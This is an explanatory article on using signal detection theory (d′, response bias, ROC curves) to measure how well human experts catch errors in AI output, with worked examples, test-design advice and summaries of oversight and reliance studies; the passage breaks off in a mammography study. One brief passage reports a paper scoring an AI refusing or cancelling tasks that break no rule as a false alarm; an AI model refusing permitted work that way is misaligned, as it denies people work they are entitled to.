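# Discernment and Blanket Skepticism in Expert Review of AI Output

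## The difference between spotting errors and distrusting everything

In expert review of AI output, a person who knows the field checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed, and keeps or overrules the mark. Reviewers can miss errors, and they can also reject correct work. Signal detection theory, which draws on statistics and psychology to describe decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides separate measures of how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she rejects outputs in general.

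Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers A and B each reject 16 of the wrong outputs. Of the 80 correct outputs, A rejects 8 and B rejects 64. Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the output was correct or wrong and whether the reviewer accepted or rejected it.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong (20)** | Hit: A 16, B 16 | Miss: A 4, B 4 |
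| **Output is right (80)** | False alarm: A 8, B 64 | Correct acceptance: A 72, B 16 |

Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is there. Here the signal is an error, so a correct rejection means that the reviewer accepts a correct output.

Because each row has a fixed total, two rates capture all the information in the table. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, which is 80% for both reviewers. The needless rejection rate, F, is the share of right outputs that she rejects, which is 10% for A and 80% for B. B's two rates are equal, as she could expect if she had rejected 80 outputs at random. Blanket skepticism means this pattern of rejecting outputs often and at similar rates whether they are wrong or right.

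*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on job tests in which candidates may use AI, scores checking the same way. Correcting an unsupported statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. The paper extends this to conduct, so refusing or cancelling a task that breaks no written rule is also a false alarm.

### Evidence and threshold

Correct outputs sometimes look wrong, as a real court case may have an implausible name or a healthy scan may contain an odd shadow, and wrong outputs often look fine. In signal detection theory, each output gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong, ranging from very weak to very strong. Plotted over many outputs, the strength of this evidence forms one bell curve for correct outputs and another for wrong ones. For a competent reviewer, the curve for wrong outputs lies further towards the strong end, but the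 curves still overlap, and no reviewer can avoid mistakes in the overlap.

A reviewer still has to say yes or no, so she needs a threshold, the strength of evidence at which she rejects the output. Wixted (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on signal detection theory, stresses that no law determines where the threshold belongs. Instructions and incentives can move it, but the observer sets it. A lower threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only a wider gap between the curves allows more hits without more false alarms.

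Discernment, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the width of that gap. Calculating it from H and F requires the function z. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a bell curve with that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

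Now put the middle of the right-output curve at zero, the middle of the wrong-output curve at d′, and the threshold at t. The simplest version of the theory gives both curves the same spread. F is the part of the right-output curve above t, which makes z(F) equal to −t. H is the part of the wrong-output curve above t, which makes z(H) equal to d′ − t. When one subtracts the first from the second, t drops out:

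d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias, written c, is the distance from the halfway point between the curves to the threshold, or t − d′/2. The same two equations give

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For Reviewer A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so her d′ is about 2.1 and her c is about 0.2. For Reviewer B, both terms are 0.84, so d′ is 0 and c is about −0.8. Her two curves coincide, and she has set a very low threshold for flagging errors.

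A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means that she leans towards rejecting them. At c = 0, the share of wrong outputs she accepts equals the share of right outputs she rejects. Reviewer A leans slightly towards accepting because she accepts 20% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the right ones. A neutral c of zero isn't necessarily best, since the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

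A reviewer with c = 0 and a d′ of 1 catches about 69% of wrong outputs and needlessly rejects about 31% of right ones. With a d′ of 2 the figures are 84% and 16%, and with a d′ of 3 they are 93% and 7%. A d′ can also be negative. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, describes an invented construction worker who claims that noise at work has left him totally deaf. In a hearing test he reports a sound on 50% of the silent trials but only 10% of the trials with a sound, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf man would score about zero, so to do this much worse than chance he must be hearing the sounds and denying them. A reviewer with a clearly negative d′ is likewise responding to some real difference between right and wrong outputs, but mistaking the signs of one for signs of the other.

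Suppose next that Reviewer A has a bad week with the AI system and grows more suspicious, while her ability to spot errors stays the same. She might now catch 18 of the 20 wrong outputs and reject 16 of the 80 right ones. Her d′ is still 2.1, but her c has fallen from 0.2 to −0.2. She rejects more than before, but nobody should call her a blanket skeptic, because she is still four and a half times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one.

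People's results sometimes vary on one measure but not the other. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared how well people and AI models could tell AI-generated portraits from real photographs. Among the human participants, d′ fell with age, while c stayed close to zero in every age group from the twenties to the sixties. Older people were worse at the task but no more or less inclined to call a portrait fake.

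### Why the usual figures fall short

An organisation that runs expert review is less likely to have a d′ than a catch rate, an accuracy figure or a log of how often reviewers overrule the AI. The table below shows those figures alongside d′ and c for the two reviewers and some others who might have checked the same 100 outputs.

| Reviewer | Catch rate (H) | Needless rejection rate (F) | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | d′ | c |
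|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 88% | 76% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| A, more suspicious | 90% | 20% | 82% | 66% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 32% | 20% | 0 | −0.8 |
| Rejects 24 outputs at random | 25% | 24% | 66% | 76% | about 0 | 0.7 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | no value | no value |

A and B have the same catch rate, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The WISE tutorial gives an example with a smaller gap, in which two people both have a hit rate of 82% but have false alarm rates of 24% and 40%, so their d′ values are 1.62 and 1.17. Relying on catch rate alone is an especially easy mistake to make when a test contains only errors, because a person who rejects everything then gets full marks. The OECS article describes the equivalent in memory research, which is showing people only faces they have seen before, and calls it a surprisingly common mistake.

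In the portrait study, the AI model claude-opus-4.8 correctly flagged 96.2% of the AI-made portraits, but it also flagged 68.2% of the real photographs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −1.1, so the model had some discernment, but much of its catch rate came from a bias toward calling images fake. Another model, llama-4-maverick, passed 98.5% of the real photographs but caught only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. A test on real photographs alone would have ranked it far above claude-opus-4.8.

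Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to what separates A and B, even though it puts them far apart, at 88% and 32%. A reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is 80% accurate, because 80% of the outputs are right, and she comes within two points of A's accuracy in A's suspicious week. B's low figure comes mostly from her threshold. She could raise her accuracy from 32% to 80% without any discernment by ceasing to reject. Samara makes both criticisms of raw accuracy in psychology in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*: it mixes sensitivity with response bias, and it depends on how common each kind of case is. If 80 of the 100 outputs had been wrong, B would have been 68% accurate with the same behavior.

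The rate of agreement with the AI is the share of outputs that the reviewer accepts. It is easy to collect because one can compute it without knowing which outputs were wrong, but for the same reason it can't show whether the reviewer rejected the right ones. A agrees with the AI 76% of the time, and so does somebody who rejects 24 outputs at random. B's 20% shows that she rejects most outputs, but not whether she is right to, since that much rejection would be about right if 80% of the AI's outputs were wrong.

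*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that people's thresholds can shift without a clear change in accuracy. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some participants worked alone. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from the language model GPT-4, with or without further help, and the recommendations were right 70% of the time. A last group could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c, the measure of threshold, was 0.19 lower among people who saw only a recommendation than among those who worked alone, and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. The group that used AI tools without a recommendation showed no significant shift.

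The signal in this experiment is a theme in the puzzle, whereas for a reviewer it is an error by the AI. The lower c therefore means that people needed less evidence to declare a theme present, not that they rejected more of the AI's advice. The sign of c depends on what the researchers counted as the signal, so any published value needs this check. The finding of equal discernment is also weaker than the title implies. Each participant judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′. The shift in c is the firmer result, and neither accuracy nor a count of agreements would have shown it.

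### From radar to the oversight of AI

Signal detection theory grew out of a problem with radar. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the radar operator of the Second World War, often alone on the south coast of Britain, who had to decide whether the dots on a screen were enemy aircraft or noise. Raising the alarm might send up fighters for nothing, but keeping quiet could let bombers through. Engineers had worked out the mathematics by 1954, and that year the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. Psychologists already had a basis for using it, since Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement, and that a person who misjudges which of two weights is heavier actually feels the wrong one as heavier rather than guessing.

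Diagnostic medicine adopted the theory's methods in the 1970s and 1980s, but it uses the word "sensitivity" differently. Psychologists use it for d′, while in medicine it means the hit rate, the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased. A radiologist who called 95% of the diseased scans diseased, and 95% of the healthy ones too, would have a sensitivity of 95% in the medical sense and a d′ of zero. From here on, "discernment" means d′ and "clinical sensitivity" means the medical measure. "Clinical specificity" is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls healthy.

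Clinical sensitivity also differs from the catch rate because it is measured over diseased patients, whereas the catch rate is measured over wrong AI outputs. A radiologist who finds a tumour raises her clinical sensitivity whether she agrees with software that correctly marked it or rejects the output of software that missed it. A study that reports only clinical sensitivity and clinical specificity pools agreement with right outputs and rejection of wrong ones, so nobody can recover H and F from it without knowing what the AI suggested in each case.

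In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. Laws and guidelines in many countries call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and the paper argues that such oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. Detection depends on a person's sensitivity, which is her ability to tell errors from correct outputs, and on her response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. So if people report more errors after a training course or a change of interface, their discernment may have improved, or they may only have lowered their threshold for reporting.

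Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong whatever the reviewer thinks of it, but an output is unfair only by some standard, and somebody has to choose that standard before anyone can classify the reviewer's decisions as hits, misses, false alarms or correct rejections. If a reviewer rejects an AI system's shortlist of job applicants because it has too few women, her rejection is a hit when fairness means equal shares, but it may be a false alarm when fairness means ranking by qualifications alone. Her d′ can therefore change with the standard even if her decisions stay the same.

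Detecting errors is also only part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. She needs causal power, meaning that her actions can make a difference to the system or its effects; a broken stop button gives her none. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and how to reduce it. She needs self-control, which she can lose if the job is too dull for any normal person to stay focused on. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Discernment belongs mainly under epistemic access, so even a reviewer with a d′ of 3 prevents no harm if her department ignores her rejections.

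A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available to the overseer and she notices them and interprets them correctly. Discernment therefore depends partly on the reviewer's working conditions. If her employer takes away the source documents or halves her time per case, her d′ will probably fall even though she is as expert as before. In the framework, intervention depends on whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether any useful action is feasible at that moment.

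The same framework ranks the ways oversight can be effective, from taking over when the AI fails, to detecting its errors, to a "synergy" in which the human and the AI together do better than either alone. Synergy requires the overseer to leave good outputs alone as well as stop bad ones, and Reviewer B would fail badly at it. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, warns that overseers can introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. It adds that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor had no power to change it.

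Regulation has so far focused more on the opposite failing. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to give automated suggestions too much weight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine an auditor's checklist that includes confirming that someone has told the overseer about this bias. An organisation could tick that box and still end up with a staff of Reviewer Bs, because a warning against trusting the AI gives people a reason to reject more without helping them choose what to reject. The paper's alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately. This would cost far more than a checklist,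 and the results might not carry over to other settings.

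## Designing and scoring a test of reviewers

An auditor can't calculate a reviewer's d′ without knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily work the auditor often learns this late or never. The practical way to measure discernment is to test reviewers on outputs whose correctness the tester has already established.

### Is there disease, or is the AI wrong?

The tester has to define the signal before choosing cases. A radiologist who reviews scans that AI software has already read answers two questions with one decision: whether there is disease and whether the AI is wrong. The signal is a diseased scan for the first question and an AI error, either a missed disease or a false mark, for the second. Each question has its own hits and false alarms, and therefore its own d′ and c.

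Suppose software reads 200 scans, 100 with disease and 100 without, and gets 80 of each right. Its 40 errors are 20 missed diseases and 20 false marks. The table shows three invented readers and somebody who accepts all the software's readings.

| | C | D | E | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diseases, rejected (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| False marks, rejected (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
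| Right marks, rejected (of 80) | 8 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Right all-clears, rejected (of 80) | 8 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| **Is there disease?** Clinical sensitivity | 82% | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| Clinical specificity | 82% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| c | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| **Is the AI wrong?** Catch rate (H) | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 10% | 17.5% | 10% | 0% |
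| d′ | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | no value |
| c | 0.6 | about 0 | 0.6 | no value |

D catches 32 of the software's errors and C catches only 20, but they diagnose equally well because D also rejects more correct outputs. The person who accepts every output has a d′ for disease close to C's without looking at any scans, because their diagnoses are all the software's.

E differs from C in the opposite way. She needs less evidence to call a scan diseased, so she lets more of the software's marks stand and overturns more of its all-clears. Her total number of rejections is the same as C's, and so are both of her figures for catching errors. Such behavior can be sensible. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person aided by a yes-or-no system does best with two thresholds for the signal, a lower one when the system has raised an alert and a higher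 one when it has not. The tester should therefore score marks and all-clears separately as well as together. E's d′ for catching errors is about 1.4 on each, but her c is 1.1 on marks and 0.3 on all-clears, so she is much more willing to overrule the software when it has found nothing.

### Choosing the cases

Every case needs a right answer that the tester can defend. This is also difficult in forensic science, because nobody can be certain who left a fingerprint at a real crime scene. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, recommend testing examiners on material whose source the researchers know. The right answer might come from a biopsy for a scan, or from the court's own record for a legal citation. Where only expert opinion is available, the experts should give it before they see the AI's output, or the answer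 key may include the AI's mistakes.

If the answer key marks a flawed output as correct, a reviewer who spots the error is scored as raising a false alarm. If 5% of the outputs marked correct are actually wrong, a perfect reviewer will have a needless rejection rate of 5%. A few cases that the best reviewers all "fail" with high confidence suggest errors in the key. The tester should decide in advance how to re-examine such cases, and then drop or re-mark them for everyone.

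The next step is to mix correct outputs with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs included on purpose. Without the correct outputs, testers could not measure the needless rejection rate or calculate d′. Robson and colleagues advise using equal numbers of each. But few workplaces have an AI that is wrong half the time, and reviewers' thresholds can shift with the error rate, so the c measured in such a test may not apply on the job.

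Good errors for a test of reviewers are hard to make. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a job test whose designers asked their AI model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials. The model refused in all five trials, and sometimes it explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. The designers now let the model write an honest draft and use code to insert the errors afterwards. The errors follow types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as a statement with no basis in the source or the omission of something relevant. Errors that the AI would never make test a skill the reviewer doesn't need. Genuine errors from the AI's past work avoid that problem, but somebody has already caught the ones on file, so they are probably easier to catch than average.

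Right and wrong outputs should also be equally hard to judge. If the seeded errors are longer than the right outputs, or slightly different in style, reviewers can learn to recognize them by those features, and their d′ will be higher in the test than at work. Giving the test to people who don't know the field is one way to check for this. If they do well, the errors can be spotted without expertise. Easy right outputs also inflate d′, by keeping false alarms down, so the job test includes true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The neatest solution is to prepare a right and a wrong version of each case and show each version to half the reviewers.

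A comparison group also shows whether the test is too easy. Robson and colleagues cite commercial proficiency tests on which fingerprint examiners did extremely well, but people with no experience could also solve many of the cases. In their own experiment, they gave 44 examiners and 44 novices 24 difficult pairs of prints, half from the same finger and half from different fingers. Examiners correctly matched 77% of the same-finger pairs and novices 70%, but examiners wrongly matched only 12% of the different-finger pairs, compared with 52% for novices. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices. A test using only same-finger pairs would have missed most of this gap.

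Small differences in difficulty matter most when an organisation tests the same people twice. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that taught nothing, followed by a second 24-case test that happened to contain a few very easy cases. Three were enough to produce a statistically significant "improvement" more than half the time. An organisation can correct for this by giving half the reviewers set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half the reverse. It can also have a separate group take both tests without the course.

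### Collecting the judgments

When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, she may have been unable to see the error, or she may have known the right answer and abandoned it for the AI's. Both count as misses, and only an unaided baseline, a record of how she or comparable reviewers judge the same cases without AI, can distinguish them. More training in the field might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

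One of the two common ways to get a baseline is a two-step test, in which the reviewer judges the case, sees the AI's output and then gives a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 used such a design. A two-step test shows exactly which decisions changed. However, a reviewer who has just committed to an answer may defend it, and in many jobs reviewers see the AI's output from the start.

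Alternatively, each reviewer can judge half the cases with AI and half without, and the halves can be swapped for other reviewers. This resembles such jobs more closely, but it shows only the AI's average effect. If the tester also wants to know whether weaker reviewers benefit more, one set of cases should measure the reviewers' skill and a separate set should measure the AI's effect. Otherwise, reviewers who scored low at first through bad luck will seem to have improved.

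The reviewer should give a verdict and say how confident she is in it. Robson and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 12, on which 1 to 6 counted as "different" and 7 to 12 as "same". For AI review, the scale could run from "sure it is right" to "sure it is wrong". With verdicts alone, the tester sees each reviewer at only one threshold and has to assume how she would do at others.

An "unsure" button works less well than a scale. In a handwriting study that Robson and colleagues discuss, professional examiners were correct on 73% of trials and answered "inconclusive" on 23%, while novices were correct on 80% and inconclusive on 8%. The novices therefore made three times as many errors, 12% against 4%. Which group did better depends on how one scores inconclusive answers. Leaving them out improves a reviewer's score, because they tend to fall on the hardest cases, and a reviewer who always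 pressed the button would never make an error. Counting them as half right penalizes caution. Robson and colleagues suggest requiring a verdict and asking separately whether the evidence is sufficient. A department whose reviewers can pass a case to a colleague could likewise record both the referral and the verdict the reviewer would have given.

The tester also needs to know what the reviewer thinks is wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer supplies the right one only when there are two possible answers. A doctor who strikes out "pneumonia" may write "tumour" when the patient has heart failure. A reviewer may also reject a report because of a true sentence and overlook the false one beside it. If a reviewer rejects 9 of 12 wrong outputs, identifies the actual error in 7 and gives the right answer in 5, her catch rate is 75%, 58% or 42%, depending on what counts as a catch.

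The job test's catch rates count corrected errors, so they aren't comparable with those from a test that asks people only to flag errors. Results should include d′ for the verdicts and, separately, the share of errors that reviewers located and repaired.

Letting reviewers use AI during the test makes their scores even harder to interpret. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that a model given a draft with errors and the source it came from corrected all the errors in 15 out of 15 runs. A reviewer allowed to paste both into a chatbot could get a high score without any discernment of her own.

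### From ratings to scores

d′ and c cannot be calculated when a rate is 0 or 1, as often happens in short tests, because z then has no finite value. Robson and colleagues describe two corrections. The first replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases used to calculate that rate. The second, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of cases with errors and to the number without. For a reviewer who catches 12 errors out of 12, the first gives a catch rate of 95.8% and the second gives 96.2%.

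Either correction can give a reviewer who shows no discernment a d′ above zero when the numbers of wrong and right outputs differ. If a reviewer accepts all of 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, the log-linear correction makes her catch rate 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and her needless rejection rate 0.5/81, or 0.6%. Her d′ is then about 0.5, although she rejected nothing. It would be zero if 50 outputs were wrong and 50 were right. Testers should say which correction they used and report the raw counts.

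Confidence ratings allow a fuller picture. Suppose that a reviewer rates 20 wrong and 20 right outputs on a four-point scale:

| | Sure it is wrong | Probably wrong | Probably right | Sure it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs (20) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right outputs (20) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

If she rejected only the outputs she was sure were wrong, she would catch 40% of the errors and needlessly reject 5% of the right outputs. If she also rejected everything she rated "probably wrong", the rates would be 70% and 20%. If she accepted only what she was sure was right, they would be 90% and 50%. Plotting these pairs with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis gives her ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.81 when straight lines join the points. The AUC is the chance that a random wrong output gets a more suspicious rating than a random right one, with ties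 counting as half. Blind guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Her d′ is 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3 at the three thresholds, so here the tester would have learned nearly as much from one threshold as from three. The values are close because the two bell curves have about the same spread. In real review, the curve for wrong outputs may be wider, since some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. Suppose it is one and a half times as wide as the curve for right outputs, and its middle is 1.5 standard deviations higher, measured on the right-output curve. A reviewer who rejects half the right outputs then has a d′ of 1.0. If she requires stronger evidence before rejecting an output, and so rejects only 16% of the right ones, her d′ rises to 1.3, and at 2% it is 1.7. Her d′ rises even though she is no better at spotting errors, because the usual formula assumes equal spreads.

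To check for this, the tester can plot z(H) against z(F) for every threshold. Under the bell-curve model the points fall on a straight line, z(H) = a + b·z(F). A slope b of 1 means equal spreads, and a slope below 1 means that the wrong outputs vary more. A version of d′ that allows for the difference is

dₐ = a × √(2 / (1 + b²))

In the example, a is 1 and b is two-thirds, so dₐ is about 1.2 whatever threshold the reviewer chooses. The AUC is an alternative that doesn't depend on bell curves, though it rose slightly as experts became more cautious in the simulations by Robson and colleagues.

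### How little a dozen errors can show

Suppose that a department seeds 12 errors among 48 right outputs, and a reviewer catches 6 of the errors and needlessly rejects 6 of the right outputs. Her H is 50% and her F is 12.5%, which gives a d′ of 1.15. The usual approximation for its standard error (SE), with φ as the height of the bell curve at a given point, is

SE² = H(1 − H) / (12 × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (48 × φ(z(F))²)

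Here φ is 0.399 for H and 0.206 for F, so the two terms are 0.131 and 0.054. They sum to 0.185, and the square root of that, 0.43, is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.3 to 2.0. With a neutral threshold, a reviewer at the bottom of that range would catch 56% of errors and reject 44% of right outputs, which is barely better than guessing. A reviewer at the top would catch 84% of errors and reject 16% of right outputs.

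Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 errors. Even with unlimited right outputs, the standard error would fall only to 0.36. Halving the current standard error would take four times as many cases of both kinds, or 48 errors and 192 right outputs. Comparing reviewers is harder because both scores are uncertain. Two people who each took this test would need d′ values about 1.2 apart for the difference to be statistically significant, so a ranking based on a dozen errors would mostly reflect chance.

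The reviewer's threshold also affects the precision of the d′ estimate. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) compares two results from a test with 14 signals and 14 non-signals. An observer with 10 hits and 4 false alarms has a d′ of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50, so the confidence interval lies just above zero. With a laxer threshold that produces 13 hits and 9 false alarms, d′ is almost the same at 1.10, but the standard error rises to 0.61. The interval then includes zero, so the test no longer shows that the observer is better than chance.

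These intervals rely on approximations that work poorly in small samples. Schwarz recommends an exact method that takes the total number of "yes" responses as given and calculates how often chance alone would produce at least as many hits as were observed. In the department's test, somebody who rejected 12 of the 60 outputs at random would catch 6 or more errors less than 1% of the time. So the reviewer almost certainly has some discernment, but the test can't measure how much.

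Testing more reviewers helps to judge the department as a whole, but only up to a point. Twenty people who see the same 12 errors make 240 decisions about them, but if two of those errors are unusually obscure, everyone's score drops. The interval for a department should therefore allow for the choice of cases as well as people. Each reviewer's d′ should be calculated separately and then averaged, because pooling everyone's hits and false alarms can understate d′. Two reviewers who each have a d′ of 2, one with a c of 1 and the other with a c of −1, have a pooled d′ of only 1.3.

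### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

Much research on AI advice doesn't report d′. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

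*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the eight possible combinations of first judgment, AI advice and final decision. The table applies them to two invented reviewers, P and Q, who each check 100 outputs with two possible answers. The AI is wrong on 20 of them.

| First judgment | AI | Final decision | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 5 |
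| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 |

The measures describe these two people very differently:

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 86% | 78% |
| Switch fraction | 44% | 37% |
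| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate (H) | 20% | 60% |
| Needless rejection rate (F) | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Q catches three times as many errors as P. Agreement and switching are both higher for P, but neither measures whether the advice she followed was right. The two relative measures do account for correctness, but they are the same for both reviewers. They cover only cases in which the reviewer's first judgment and the AI disagree, and P's main weakness is in the cases they leave out. On 15 of the 20 wrong outputs, she had made the same mistake as the AI, so she saw nothing to object to.

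*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves those cases out, restricting its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements, because other cases don't clearly show reliance on the AI. P would have got those 15 cases wrong without any advice, so the AI can't have misled her. The exclusion is fair for a researcher who studies how people handle conflicting advice, but anyone who runs a review process also needs to know how many errors get through, including those the reviewer shares with the AI. Campagner and colleagues point out that rates of this kind also have wider confidence intervals because they rest on fewer cases. P's relative self-reliance of 80%, for example, comes from five outputs.

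Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be reported together, because a change in a reviewer's threshold for accepting advice raises one and lowers the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The comparison groups differ, but we would expect this pattern if examples make people more willing to accept advice of any quality.

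A single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide such a shift, because when most advice is right, simply following more of it raises the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

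Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. A person who does better with AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to such results, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the human's answer and the AI's in each case.

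Suppose that always following either the human or the AI, whichever is more accurate overall, would give 80% accuracy, that the ideal decision-maker would reach 90%, and that real people reach 82%. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as these people do might reach 87%. Of the 10 percentage points that good choices could add, the people lose 3 by following the AI too often or too seldom, and 5 by following it in the wrong cases. The first loss corresponds roughly to a badly placed threshold and the second to weak discernment, both measured in lost accuracy. But the method requires a good estimate of the ideal decision-maker's accuracy, and it also defines reliance only where the human and the AI disagree.

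### When accepting good advice is the "hit"

Langer and colleagues treat an error in the AI's output as the signal, as the scoring here does. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, build on their approach but label the outcomes the other way round. Following right advice is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. Converting their rates takes two subtractions:

H = 1 − their false alarm rate

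F = 1 − their hit rate

Because z(1 − p) equals −z(p), d′ is the same under both conventions but c changes sign. A negative c, which in their paper means that people are inclined to accept advice, here means that they are inclined to reject it.

Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake hotel reviews. When people's first judgment conflicted with the AI's, they accepted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Among these disagreements, H is therefore 80% and F is 66%, so d′ is about 0.4 and c is about −0.6. People tended to reject the AI's advice and were only slightly better than chance at telling wrong advice from correct advice.

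Including the cases where people initially agreed with the AI changes the result. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. People initially disagreed with it in 34% of all cases, made up of 21% where it was right and 13% where it was wrong. If nobody changed an answer that already matched the AI's, as the paper's model assumes, people rejected about 45% of all wrong outputs and 18% of all right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.5, so over the whole set of outputs the same people leaned towards accepting. When they disagreed with the AI, they rarely switched to its answer, but on more than 40% of its errors they had made the same mistake themselves and so accepted the output.

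## When radiologists follow wrong suggestions

When a reviewer and an AI system make the same mistake, the reviewer may have made it independently or taken it from the AI. Radiologists are good subjects for finding out which, because a biopsy or later scan often shows the correct diagnosis, and researchers can give the same radiologist the same scan with and without AI advice.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

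In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, which helps doctors decide what to do next. A new AI system appeared to suggest a category for each one, but the system did not exist and the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

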